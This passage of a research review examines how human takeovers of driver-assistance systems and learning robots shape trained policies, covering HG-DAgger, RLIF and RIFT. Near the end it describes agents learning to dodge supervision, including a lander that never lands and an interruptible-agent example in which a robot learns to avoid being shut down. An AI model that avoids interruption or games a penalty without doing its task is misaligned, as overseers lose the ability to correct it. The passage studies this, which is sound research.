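Recordings don't rely on drivers' memories, but they show the scene and not the driver's reason. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents the largest set cited here, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers of 99 vehicle models. Each 20-second clip centres on the moment when driver assistance switched off. About two-thirds of the clips come from manufacturers' own systems, and the rest from openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their cars.

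Wang and Zhou labelled each clip by what was happening on the road:

| Scene | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

About 60% of the takeovers therefore accompanied a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic control. Many of these drivers probably took over because they had reached their turning, or a red light that the system could not handle. Wang and Zhou, citing *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) among others, note that drivers also switch assistance off to carry out manoeuvres like these. Drivers who do so may not be judging the system's driving, so it would make little sense to penalise a car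 for these takeovers.

The labels are approximate. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time. Some clips may also show the system switching itself off, since the recordings do not always make clear what ended the automated driving.

The remaining takeovers, in which the car was staying in its lane or following traffic, are more relevant to caution. Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 of them. For those where the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two would take to meet if neither changed speed. They took the lowest value in the five seconds before each takeover, and the median of these was 12.8 seconds, compared with the 2.5 seconds they mark as a low margin.

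This suggests that many drivers act well before an emergency, but it doesn't show that they act too early. A car 13 seconds from a stationary queue still has to brake, and its driver may have waited to see whether it would. The danger often grew after the takeover. Of 2,031 cases in which the gap was still closing when assistance switched off, 78.5% reached a lower time to collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Braking takes time to have an effect, so a driver who waits until the margin is small may brake too late.

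Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 clips selected for low safety margins, abrupt movement or a strong reaction by the driver. In 323 of these, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle was plainly visible on the video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared there late or did not match them. The recordings don't show which component was responsible, or whether the driver noticed anything wrong. Still, a driver in these cases would have had good reason to doubt that the car had detected the vehicle ahead.

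### Comparing the car with a human driver

One part of the study examines whether drivers take over when the car behaves differently from a human driver. It uses a quantity called looming, which is the closing speed divided by the distance. A car 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 5/50 = 0.10 per second. At 25 metres and the same closing speed, the looming would be 0.20 per second.

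Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after a takeover. The model brakes harder when looming is greater, and harder still at high speed. They then applied the model to the period before takeovers, when the car was still driving itself, to predict where a human driver would have been one second later. The car's excess looming was its looming minus the model's, so if the car's was 0.10 and the model's was 0.09, the excess was 0.01.

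Of 1,887 episodes in which a car closed on the one ahead, 308 ended with the assistance switching off. Takeovers were more common when excess looming was greater. Each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, after allowing for speed, current looming and other conditions. Adding excess looming to the forecast improved its score only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

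The result fits the idea in Korkmaz and Bıyık's model that supervisors compare the agent's action with what they would do themselves. It doesn't show whether the supervisor or the agent was right. Wang and Zhou built their human reference from people who had just taken over. If those people brake earlier than necessary, the reference includes their caution, and a car that brakes at a good time will show excess looming. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they cannot know how a situation would have developed if the assistance had stayed on.

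### When a robot arm stops making progress

In a simulator, researchers can estimate the value of an action directly, so they can check whether takeovers follow the threshold rule. Teegavarapu and colleagues ran this check with eight people who had experience controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a hand controller.

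The team trained a separate program on each task until it performed well, then used its value estimates to score the arm's actions. They compared moments when people took over with moments when they did not. The value of the arm's latest action relative to the best action was nearly identical in both cases, although under the threshold rule it should have been much lower before a takeover.

What did differ was the progress the arm had made recently. Before a takeover, the value of its situation had typically levelled off or fallen. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a new rule for simulated supervisors. In slightly changed notation, it is

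$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{high}} & \text{if } V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta \\ p_{\text{low}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

V(s) is the value of being in situation s, which rises as the arm gets closer to finishing. Under the rule, the supervisor takes over with the higher probability if this value has risen by less than δ over the last k steps.

The two rules can give different results when small delays add up. Suppose that each step of delay reduces the value of finishing by 1%. If an arm hovers above a can for one step, the loss is only 1%, which few supervisors would notice. After 30 steps the loss is about 26%, because 0.99 to the power of 30 is about 0.74. A supervisor who judges each action separately and tolerates a loss of 5% never takes over, because each action loses only 1%, but one who considers the last 30 steps together would have taken over by then.

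The team tested the rules on takeovers that they had not used to choose the settings:

| Rule for predicting takeovers | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the participants' average rate | 8% | 8% |
| Large value loss in the latest action | 11% | 45% |
| Little recent progress | 18% | 61% |

The value-loss rule's takeover predictions were right only slightly more often than the random rule's. The progress rule did better, but more than four out of five of the takeovers it predicted never happened. Both rules evidently miss much of what makes people take over. The progress rule was more useful for comparing training methods, since simulated supervisors that followed it ranked six methods in the same order as four real supervisors did.

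The participants may also have been told when to intervene. Teegavarapu and colleagues first introduced them to an "intervention protocol", and write that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making insufficient progress. If the protocol told them to do this, the study partly measures how well people follow instructions. The pattern held for all eight participants and all three tasks, which would be unsurprising if they had all had the same briefing.

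People who noticed that an arm had stalled did not always know how to help it. Each participant chose a better action than the arm in between 52% and 70% of corrections. After an average action during a takeover, the task would take 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times in demonstrations where people did the whole task themselves. In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended further from finishing than it was when the person stepped in.

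### Why the robot studies find impatience

People supervising the simulated arm took over because it was doing too little. Test drivers, by contrast, are instructed to take over whenever they are in doubt, and some Tesla users took over before the car had attempted anything. One plausible explanation for the difference is that failures are less serious in simulation. When a simulated arm drops a can, nothing breaks, nobody is hurt, and the next attempt starts moments later.

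In the merging example, the supervisor who judged by the worst 5% of outcomes braked because pL/α was 40, above the threshold of 10. If the loss from a conflict is only 5 seconds instead of 200, pL/α falls to 1. Even if this supervisor also believes a conflict is four times as likely as it is, pL/α is only 4, and they leave the agent alone. A person with the same risk attitude in both settings can therefore look timid in a car and relaxed when supervising a simulated arm.

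The supervisor's own time may also matter. A participant has to wait while an arm hovers, whereas a safety driver loses nothing by a delay. The robot's competence could matter too, because an arm that is still learning stalls often and gives its supervisor many real failures to respond to. The participants also already knew how to operate robots, so they may have been less nervous than newcomers.

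Guo and colleagues found that web users stepped in early to prevent irreversible mistakes in particular, which gives some support to the idea that stakes explain takeovers. But these settings differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of stakes. A cleaner test, based on the household robot that Korkmaz and Bıyık imagine, could have the same people supervise the same arm as it moves past a plastic jar and then a glass one, with the same chance of a collision each time.

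If stakes do explain the contrast, experiments on simulated arms will tend to underestimate how much caution agents inherit from their supervisors. Takeovers that follow a stall teach an agent to keep moving, so a training method can perform well on them without being tested on a frightened supervisor's takeovers. The same method might behave quite differently with takeovers from a test car.

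## How copying corrections makes an agent slow

The effect of a nervous driver's takeovers on a car depends on how engineers train on them. The simplest method, which HG-DAgger uses, is to copy the corrections. A policy that copies a person's actions also copies the person's speed, so cautious corrections can slow an agent down even without rewards or penalties.

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a parked van at 30 km/h. The road is wide and the sensors show that nobody is near the van, so continuing at that speed would cause no value loss. The supervisor worries that someone might step out, so they take over, pass the van at 10 km/h and return control. Training on this correction makes the policy more likely to brake whenever the sensors record something similar.

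The log doesn't include the supervisor's reason for braking. No two vans stand in exactly the same place, so the policy has to generalise. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the next version of the car may slow down for other vans, and perhaps for skips and bus shelters, many of which the same supervisor would have let it pass at full speed.

### Why slow moments fill the log

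Suppose the car passes 100 vans and the supervisor brakes for five of them. HG-DAgger stores only the stretches in which the human drove, so the 95 passes the supervisor accepted add nothing to the data, and every new example of a van shows the supervisor braking. Any examples of passing a van at normal speed must come from the original demonstrations.

Some methods also keep the agent's own driving, which puts the 95 uneventful passes back into the data. The slow passes are still overrepresented, because the software records at fixed time intervals. A car at 10 km/h takes three times as long to pass a van as a car at 30 km/h, so it produces three times as many samples. The five slow passes therefore produce as many samples as 15 fast ones. They make up 5% of the passes but about 14% (15/110) of the samples.

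A cautious supervisor is unlikely to reverse the effect later. Once the car slows down for vans by itself, it no longer worries them, so they leave it alone and the next round's data contain no correction towards driving faster. Pushing the policy the other way would take an impatient supervisor, like the Tesla drivers who sped up to close a gap.

### How weighting amplifies a correction

Corrections are usually scarce compared with the rest of the data. Engineers often give them extra weight, since otherwise the policy might barely change. If corrections make up a share f of the data but a share w of each training batch, then

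$$\frac{\text{weight of one correction}}{\text{weight of one ordinary sample}} = \frac{w/f}{(1-w)/(1-f)}$$

When corrections make up 5% of the data but half of each batch, each moment of the supervisor's braking counts as much as (0.5/0.05) ÷ (0.5/0.95) = 19 moments of ordinary driving.

The effect on the car's speed depends on the type of policy. A common type outputs one action for each situation and is trained to minimise the squared difference between that action and the recorded one. Where the recordings disagree, it learns their weighted average. If 95% of the samples taken beside vans show 30 km/h and 5% show 10 km/h, the average is 29 km/h, and a passenger would hardly notice the difference. If the slower samples are drawn more often, so that they make up half of each batch, the average drops to 20 km/h.

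*Leveraging Human Risk Sensitivity for Enriching Imitation Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Oh, 2024), gives an example of such averaging on a real robot. A demonstrator swept two gears off a table, sometimes starting with one and sometimes with the other. Policies that could represent only one action steered between the gears and reached neither. Policies that can represent several actions avoid this problem, but in the van example they might brake to 10 km/h for half the vans and pass the rest at 30 km/h.

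Several systems weight their training data. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe Sirius, which trains robots while they work, using a version of behavioural cloning that weights data according to takeovers. Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, trained a two-armed robot on tasks such as folding a towel and packing a box. In each round, they drew a third of the training samples from the newest takeovers and the rest from all the older data. They cite Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, as a precedent for giving takeover data a fixed weight.

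The resulting amplification was smaller than 19. With an operator deciding when to take over, the first round produced an average of 78 seconds of corrections per task, compared with 977 seconds of original demonstrations. Each second of correction counted about six times as much as a second of demonstration. In the second round, these corrections joined the older data and lost their extra weight.

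Weighting corrections more heavily amplifies good ones as much as bad ones. It does harm when the corrections are worse than the behaviour they replace.

### How good are people's corrections?

The best measurements come from a study in which Teegavarapu and colleagues observed eight people supervising a simulated arm. For every participant, corrections were less efficient than demonstrations of the whole task. In 83% of takeovers, the arm progressed more slowly than it would have under a well-trained program. This includes 30% in which it lost progress and 53% in which it moved towards the goal, but slowly.

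Most corrections were still better than what the half-trained arm was about to do, but that is a much lower standard than the best available action. If the best action would finish a task in 100 steps and a typical correction in 200, copying the correction helps an agent that needs 400 steps but slows one that needs 150. HG-DAgger keeps old corrections in the training set, so those that improved a poor policy in the first round are still there when the policy has become better than them.

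The team also varied the skill of simulated supervisors. HG-DAgger learned about as well as the more elaborate methods when corrections were perfect, but fell behind the team's own method when they were weaker. The team's method uses corrections as hints about what to try and doesn't rely on copying them closely. HG-DAgger also fell behind when four real people supervised the arm, which Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute to its heavy reliance on imitating poor corrections.

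This is good evidence that copying corrections can pass on inefficiency, but not that the inefficiency comes from caution. The team did not measure participants' attitudes to risk, and even a calm person might have been clumsy under the study's conditions. Participants steered with a SpaceMouse, a small puck they pushed in the direction they wanted the arm to go. The software let them move, open and close the gripper, but not rotate it. They also had to take over in the middle of a task, often after something had gone wrong.

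Some of the inefficiency may have come from a difference in strategy. By the end of training, the arm's preferred actions generally scored at least as well as the human corrections in the same situations. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this partly to people and policies finding different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A person who steers the arm to the other side loses time without being cautious.

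### Keeping control for too long

Supervisors also decide when to hand control back. Suppose an operator needs four seconds to free a robot's gripper from a towel, then keeps control for four more to make sure all is well. Half of the correction shows the operator doing something the policy could already do. If the operator is slower than the policy, the last four seconds teach the policy to be slow when nothing is wrong, and weighting makes them count more in training than the older samples.

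Tang and Zhi give this as a reason to let software decide when control changes hands. Their program checks the robot's observations and planned actions against recordings of successful runs. If the plan fails to match twice in a row, the operator gets control. While the operator is working, the program keeps checking what the policy would do and returns control once the plan matches the recordings again. In the manual version, the operator decided both when to take over and when to give control back.

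After two rounds on seven tasks, operators had spent an average of 180 seconds in control per task with manual switching and 123 seconds with automatic switching. Policies trained with manual switching completed 69% of their test runs, compared with 80% for those trained with automatic switching. Tang and Zhi explain that manual takeovers can continue into situations the policy already handles, so the useful part makes up less of the correction.

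They did not measure how much of each manual takeover came after the recovery, so this explanation is unconfirmed. It also doesn't fit every task. When the robot had to fold a towel and put it in a box, operators spent less time in control with manual switching than with automatic switching (83 seconds against 112), but the policy did worse (60% against 84%). Automatic switching also changes when takeovers begin, which may matter as much as when they end. In two other tasks the manual version did better, but only by one test run out of 25.

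An anxious operator could well keep control for longer than a relaxed one, so the policy would learn from their caution in handing back control as well as in taking over. Slow reactions or a fumbled button would also prolong the takeover and have the same effect. Tang and Zhi report how often the finished policies succeeded, which would not reveal a slowdown, since a policy can become slower and still complete the task every time.

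### Caution or clumsy equipment?

For speed itself, the clearest evidence comes from a robot system that learns from full demonstrations. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ALOHA Lightning*, wanted to know why trained robots move so much more slowly than people. In the usual set-up, called puppeteering, an operator moves a pair of leader arms and the robot's arms mirror them. Yao and colleagues instead put handles on the robot's own arms, so that the operator could guide them directly. They then trained policies on demonstrations from each set-up:

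| Task | Trained by puppeteering | Trained by hand-guiding |
|---|---|---|
| Separating two stacked cups | 8.84 s, 75% success | 3.97 s, 90% success |
| Putting a battery into a remote control | 17.87 s, 55% success | 5.70 s, 85% success |
| Clearing a table | 16.05 s, 90% success | 6.81 s, 100% success |

The hand-guided policies ran at close to the speed of the people who trained them. Operators had demonstrated the cup task against a four-second timer and the battery task in under seven seconds. Running the puppeteering policy for the battery task at double frequency cut its success from 55% to 15%, so speeding up the slow policies was not an easy fix.

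A user study helps explain the slowness. Seven volunteers with little or no experience of controlling robots tried both set-ups. They had three minutes to get used to each one, watched an expert, and then made ten timed attempts to insert the battery as quickly as they could. Their times on the two set-ups differed by more than 50%, and hand-guiding was up to three times as fast. Experienced operators showed the gap too. Yao and colleagues attributed hand-guiding's advantage mainly to sitting closer to the work and feeling what the arms touched.

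The same people did the same task under the same instruction to hurry, so a difference in temperament can't explain the gap. The operators moved slowly when puppeteering because they couldn't see or feel well enough to move faster, though an engineer who saw only those recordings might conclude that they were timid. Their slowness was a kind of caution, and sensible given the equipment, but the trained robot doesn't need it because it isn't controlled through leader arms.

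The way a policy runs can also slow it down. When Yao and colleagues used hand-guided demonstrations of the battery task, averaging overlapping predictions at every step raised the time from 5.70 to 10.18 seconds, which they attribute to the extra computation. Anyone who suspects that a policy is slow because it inherited caution would first have to rule out such delays.

Equipment affects corrections as well as full demonstrations. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026), an operator corrected the same policy with a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller and a leader arm. The robot had to lower a disc onto a pole with two millimetres to spare. The keyboard corrections took 261 seconds to collect, and the policy retrained on them succeeded in 66% of trials. The figures were 333 seconds and 74% for the virtual-reality controller, and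 227 seconds and 86% for the leader arm. Slower corrections were not always worse, since the virtual-reality ones took the longest to collect but produced a better policy than the keyboard ones.

They also found that gentler movement can save time. When the robot moved twice as far as the operator's hand, it arrived sooner but overshot and wobbled. During the final alignment it strayed about 6.5 mm sideways on average, compared with 2.4 mm when it moved half as far as the hand. The task took fewer attempts and less time overall at the finer setting, although the first few seconds of each correction might have looked hesitant.

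Researchers could separate the effects of caution and equipment in takeover data by changing one and holding the other constant. If the same people correct the same robot faster with a better device, at least some of their slowness came from the old one. The test with a plastic and a glass jar, suggested earlier, would instead keep the device the same and raise the stakes. To find out whether a supervisor's own risk attitude matters, researchers would also need to compare more and less risk-averse people, and then train a policy on each person's takeovers.

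None of the experiments above did this. Yao and colleagues show that policies can inherit the pace of full demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues show that people's corrections are often inefficient and that an agent which copies them closely can perform worse as a result. These results make it plausible that agents inherit caution from corrections, but they don't demonstrate it.

### Slowness as information about danger

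Removing all slowness from the data would be a mistake, because people often slow down for a good reason. Someone threading a needle moves quickly until the thread is near the eye, then slows down to be accurate. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, use it to identify where a robot might hit something, without giving the robot a map of the obstacles.

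Their robot first learns how fast the demonstrator moves in each situation s. It estimates the average speed μ(s) and how much the speed varies, σ(s), and combines them with its own uncertainty about what to do:

$$\text{Risk}(s) = \frac{1}{\mu(s) + \sigma(s)} \times \text{uncertainty}(s)$$

Suppose a person moves at 10 cm per second in open space, with a variation of 2, and at 2 cm per second in a narrow gap, with a variation of 0.5. The first factor is 1/(10 + 2) = 1/12 in the open and 1/(2 + 0.5) = 1/2.5 in the gap, 4.8 times as large. An uncertainty that is harmless in the open can therefore push the risk past the threshold in the gap, at which point the robot stops and asks the person to take control.

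Four people with robotics experience trained a real arm in this way to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with a clearance of two millimetres. With the best version of the method, every training run and every test run of the finished policies succeeded. When the robot used only its own uncertainty to decide when to ask for help, about 40% of training runs succeeded, and the finished policies succeeded in 42.5% of test runs on the first task and 55% on the second. The demonstrators' slowness evidently carried information that the robot could not get from its own uncertainty.

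The conditions were favourable, however. All four people practised on progressively tighter versions of the task until they succeeded several times in a row, so they knew where the dangers were. Bells marked how much time was left, which discouraged dawdling. Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that their method assumes a demonstrator who is sensitive to precision. Somebody who rushes through narrow gaps would not show the robot where it needs to be careful.

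A nervous demonstrator causes a different problem by slowing down more in some places than in others. Someone who slows down only near a harmless cable makes the cable look like a tight gap, and the robot will tend to ask for help there. Someone who moves at half speed everywhere does little harm to the risk estimate. The first factor doubles in every situation, but Oh and Matsubara set the threshold so that a fixed share of the training situations counts as risky, so roughly the same places are still classed as risky. Awkward equipment can also distort the estimate if it slows people down unevenly. Oh's thesis lists both differences between people and the choice of interface as open problems.

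The method uses slowness to decide when a human should take control, but the policy still learns by copying the demonstrator's velocities, so it learns to move slowly too. The task requires this in the gap, but beside the harmless cable the policy is slow only because the demonstrator was cautious there.

One of Oh and Matsubara's simulations suggests that a cautious supervisor can harm a policy without making it slow. A small disc had to travel through two narrow openings without touching the walls. For the HG-DAgger comparison, a program acted as the supervisor, and the researchers timed its takeovers to prevent failures. Training was very safe, but the finished policy succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 79% when control passed to the supervisor at random moments and 100% for the best version of Oh and Matsubara's method. They explain that the "conservative expert" kept stepping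 in at the same place, so the policy learned too little about the rest of the course. A human supervisor who always takes over at the first sign of trouble could leave the same gap in the data, since the agent would rarely get into enough trouble for anyone to show it how to recover.

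## How penalising takeovers makes an agent avoid the task

A takeover penalty changes what an agent attempts. Slow corrections don't slow the agent down directly, because it doesn't copy the supervisor's driving. Suppose a supervisor brakes whenever a car starts to merge onto a busy road. Under RLIF, which penalises only takeovers, a car that waits at the junction and never tries to merge gets the highest possible score.

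An early method avoided this problem by also rewarding the agent for its task. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play three Atari games while two of the researchers watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours. When the agent chose an action they considered catastrophic, they replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The rest of the time it earned points from the game as usual, so doing nothing was a poor strategy.

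In the table-tennis game Pong, the researchers declared the bottom of the screen off limits. Takeovers there were needless, because going there does no harm under the game's ordinary scoring. The agent never entered the zone and still mastered the game, because it could win from the rest of the screen and the points gave it an incentive to do so.

After the first few hours, a program trained on the researchers' decisions replaced them. Saunders and colleagues describe making such a program very cautious at first, so that it blocks many harmless actions, and then relaxing it until the agent can learn the task. They could use the game's score to check whether the agent was learning. When the agent's only reward comes from the takeovers, there is no such score to check whether the supervisor is too cautious.

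RLIF omits the task reward because one is often hard to write. Luo and colleagues give the example of unfolding a cloth, where a program would have to track the cloth's shape to compute the reward. Without that reward, the agent can learn the purpose of the task only from its initial data and the supervisor's behaviour.

### The behaviours with the fewest takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues worked out when avoiding takeovers is enough to learn a task. They describe a policy by d(s, a), the share of the time it spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. The supervisor takes over with probability φ(s, a). The policy's takeover rate is then

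$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The policies with the lowest takeover rate form a set, D_min. The rate is a weighted sum, so any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. Pronovost and colleagues picture all possible policies as filling a many-sided solid, where D_min is a face or possibly just a single corner.

The merging car shows why the size of the set matters. Suppose that it can merge into a good gap, which is worth 8 seconds, merge into one that is far too small, which is worth −100, or wait, which is worth nothing. Three supervisors with different habits leave it with different options:

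| What the supervisor stops | Behaviour without takeovers | Value per junction |
|---|---|---|
| Merging into small gaps | Good merges, waiting, or any mixture | 0 to 8 seconds |
| Merging into small gaps, and waiting | Good merges only | 8 seconds |
| All merging | Waiting only | 0 seconds |

The first supervisor prevents accidents but gives no hint that the car is supposed to get anywhere. Waiting and merging well are equally good at avoiding takeovers, so the choice between them depends on a further rule. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, in its idealised form, RLIF behaves as if the task reward were zero. Its learning algorithm favours randomness, so it produces the most random behaviour that avoids takeovers. At this junction, the car would merge half the time and wait half the time, for an average of 4 seconds.

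A real network would probably do worse. If it sometimes confuses good gaps with small ones, it will apply part of the penalty for small gaps to good ones, which makes waiting more likely.

Pronovost and colleagues call takeovers informative when all the policies in D_min do about equally well on the task, and they argue that avoiding takeovers is then enough for good performance. But this definition only compares policies within D_min, which could all do badly. The supervisor who stops all merging leaves only one behaviour, so the takeovers are perfectly informative by this definition even though the behaviour is useless. A cautious supervisor can therefore cause trouble by objecting to so little that the agent can avoid the task, or by objecting to so much that the agent can't do the task without a takeover.

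### Why RLIF often works

Luo and colleagues have nevertheless used RLIF to train real robots, with a human operator supervising. After six rounds, a robot arm fitted a peg in all 20 test attempts, and after seven rounds, another policy unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20.

One likely reason is that the operator took over whenever the arm seemed to be performing suboptimally, not only when it was about to break something. Like the second supervisor in the table, who also objects to waiting, the operator would presumably have taken over if the arm had hovered. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so a stall was easy to notice. The training data also started with five imperfect demonstrations of the task.

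Luo and colleagues state that their theory assumes the supervisor decides when to take over based on how badly the agent is doing, and does not object to behaviour that matches their own. A nervous supervisor can break both assumptions. They break the second when they brake for a merge they would have made themselves.

Their simulations also show what happens when the supervisor misjudges the agent. In the walking task with the weak expert, a separate program decided when the expert took over. The agent reached about 103% of the reference level when that program's judgement was good, 67% when it was mediocre and 34% when it was poor. The programs made errors of many kinds, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of caution.

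### Staying close to the prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues propose a different way to choose among policies that avoid takeovers. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy, usually one trained on demonstrations, and charges the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

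The first term in the brackets is the takeover penalty. The second measures how far the choices of the new policy, π, differ from those of the prior policy, π₀, in the same situation. The weight ω sets how heavily this difference is penalised, and γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less.

Suppose the prior policy merges into a good gap 70% of the time, merges into a small gap 10% of the time and waits the other 20%. Its average value is 0.7 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.4 seconds. The first supervisor in the table stops only the small-gap merges. With a very small ω, RIFT drops those merges and keeps the other two actions in their old proportions, so the car merges in 70/90, or about 78%, of cases. The average value is then 6.2 seconds, compared with 4 for the idealised RLIF. The information that the car is meant to merge comes from the prior policy, because the takeovers don't contain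 it.

RIFT therefore needs a prior policy that has learned something about the task. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by building one that had learned only to avoid takeovers. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed its performance. A prior policy that has already learned to be cautious is a problem for the same reason. If engineers use each round's policy as the prior for the next, and a car stops merging in the first round, the second round is likely to do little to make it merge again.

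### What the prior policy can't prevent

The proof that RIFT improves on the prior policy shows that RIFT's policy will have a lower takeover rate, unless the prior policy's rate is already the lowest possible. If the supervisor takes over only for good reasons, a lower rate probably means the agent does the task better too. But if the supervisor is nervous, the agent can lower the rate by merging less often.

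For a single decision, the objective has a simple solution:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$$

Each action's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that gets smaller the more often the supervisor stops that action, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the supervisor stops 90% of good merges and all bad ones. With ω = 0.1, the factor for good merges is e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001, and the car waits almost every time. With ω = 1, the factor is about 0.41, and the car still makes good merges in 55% of cases.

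But with the higher weight, the car also keeps making bad merges. It now pulls into a small gap 7% of the time, only slightly less often than before, and loses 2.7 seconds on average. Engineers can't use a single value of ω to separate needless takeovers from justified ones when the supervisor makes both almost equally often. They could choose a better value by measuring how well the trained agent does the task, but they would need a score that does not come from the supervisor.

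### Avoiding the ground in Lunar Lander

Pronovost and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation, mostly in Lunar Lander, a game where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a target area. They trained an expert program on the game's real score and made prior policies by copying its play. Their simulated supervisors could stop the agent but not steer it.

One supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The rule is sensible, but a lander that stays in the air never breaks it. RLIF learned to avoid the ground, while RIFT learned to land. RLIF's behaviour also varied widely between training runs. This fits the theory, because RLIF's reward does not favour one way of avoiding takeovers over another.

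RIFT's lander sometimes crashed when the supervisor's rules concerned only the horizontal direction, because those rules did not discourage hitting the ground.

An agent may also attempt the task but do it badly. In Half Cheetah, where a simulated runner should move forward as fast as possible, the RLIF agent bounced up and down and advanced slowly, while the RIFT agent ran faster.

### A supervisor who would have stopped the expert

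In a further Lunar Lander test, Pronovost and colleagues came closest to simulating an overcautious supervisor. They tightened the limit on descent speed until it ruled out part, and finally all, of the expert's own descent, so the supervisor would have stopped a lander that was flying as well as the expert.

The lander again avoided the ground under RLIF. Under RIFT it still landed, but it approached the landing area more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy. It could also circle back and try again if its first attempt failed, which neither of them did. Pronovost and colleagues present these as surprising new ways to solve the task, and they count in RIFT's favour.

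This is also the best demonstration so far of a penalty making a policy more cautious. The trained policy flew more slowly than the prior policy, and the supervisor's stops were the only new influence. The expert had been trained to maximise the game score, so there is little reason to think that the slower descent scored better. The policy also can't have learned to slow down by copying the supervisor, because the supervisor never flew the lander.

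The result depends on the agent having a slower way to land, which let it satisfy the supervisor and still finish, just as the Pong agent could win without visiting the bottom of the screen. If the supervisor had stopped every approach to the ground, the agent could not have done both. As ω approaches zero, RIFT's lander would also have to stay in the air.

Pronovost and colleagues used simulated supervisors in all of these tests because it is hard to control precisely when a person intervenes. The rule about descent speed was fixed and always applied. A real supervisor's limit may shift as they grow tired or get used to the agent, so their takeovers might slow an agent down more or less than the simulated ones did.

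### False and delayed takeovers

In another series of tests, the supervisor followed the usual threshold rule but also stopped the lander at random. The first column below gives the chance that a good landing attempt would contain at least one false stop, and the others give the trained agents' success rates without a supervisor:

| Chance of a false stop | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 99% |
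| 40% | 58% | 97% |
| 80% | 47% | 92% |
| 95% | 38% | 85% |
| 99% | 59% | 61% |

RIFT tolerated a great many false stops. Only at 99% did its advantage disappear, and RLIF's results were erratic throughout.

These figures are weak evidence about nervous people, however. If a landing takes 200 steps, an 80% chance of a false stop per attempt is only about 0.8% per step. The stops are spread over everything the lander does, so they don't single out any manoeuvre. A nervous supervisor who brakes for 90% of merges concentrates the penalties on merging. The test with the stricter speed limit resembles this much more closely.

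The experiments also tested delayed stops. A person needs time to react, so the action just before a takeover may not be the one that caused it. When the stop came 32 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell from 62% to 1%, because it penalised whatever the lander was doing when the stop arrived. RIFT stayed at 99% even with a delay of 64 steps, apparently because the prior policy made up for the imprecise signal.

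False stops did more harm to RIFT than missed ones. When the supervisor failed to react to 99% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time. A false stop ends the attempt, so the agent doesn't see what would have come next, while a missed stop weakens the penalty.

### Avoidance without a penalty

A takeover can discourage an action even if the engineers set the penalty to zero. Pronovost and colleagues found this when they looked at how the training software records the end of an attempt.

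After each step, the software estimates how much reward is still to come. When the supervisor stops the agent, the software can treat the stop as a real ending, with no further reward, or it can treat the recording as cut short and keep the estimate of what would have followed. The training targets are

$$\text{real ending: } -e \qquad\qquad \text{recording cut short: } -e + \gamma V(s')$$

Here e is 1 if the supervisor stopped the agent and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the estimated future reward from the next situation.

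Suppose a supervisor stops an agent that expects to earn 60 more points. If the software records the stop as a real ending, the agent loses all 60, far more than it would lose from a penalty of 1. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by removing the penalty and recording each stop as a real ending. Although nothing rewarded a change from the prior policy, the agent learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers recommend recording the stop as a cut in the data.

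Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a similar effect with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, so it should go outside. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Going outside is then worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 on average, less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody penalised it or wanted it to stop fetching boxes.

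### Hidden outcomes

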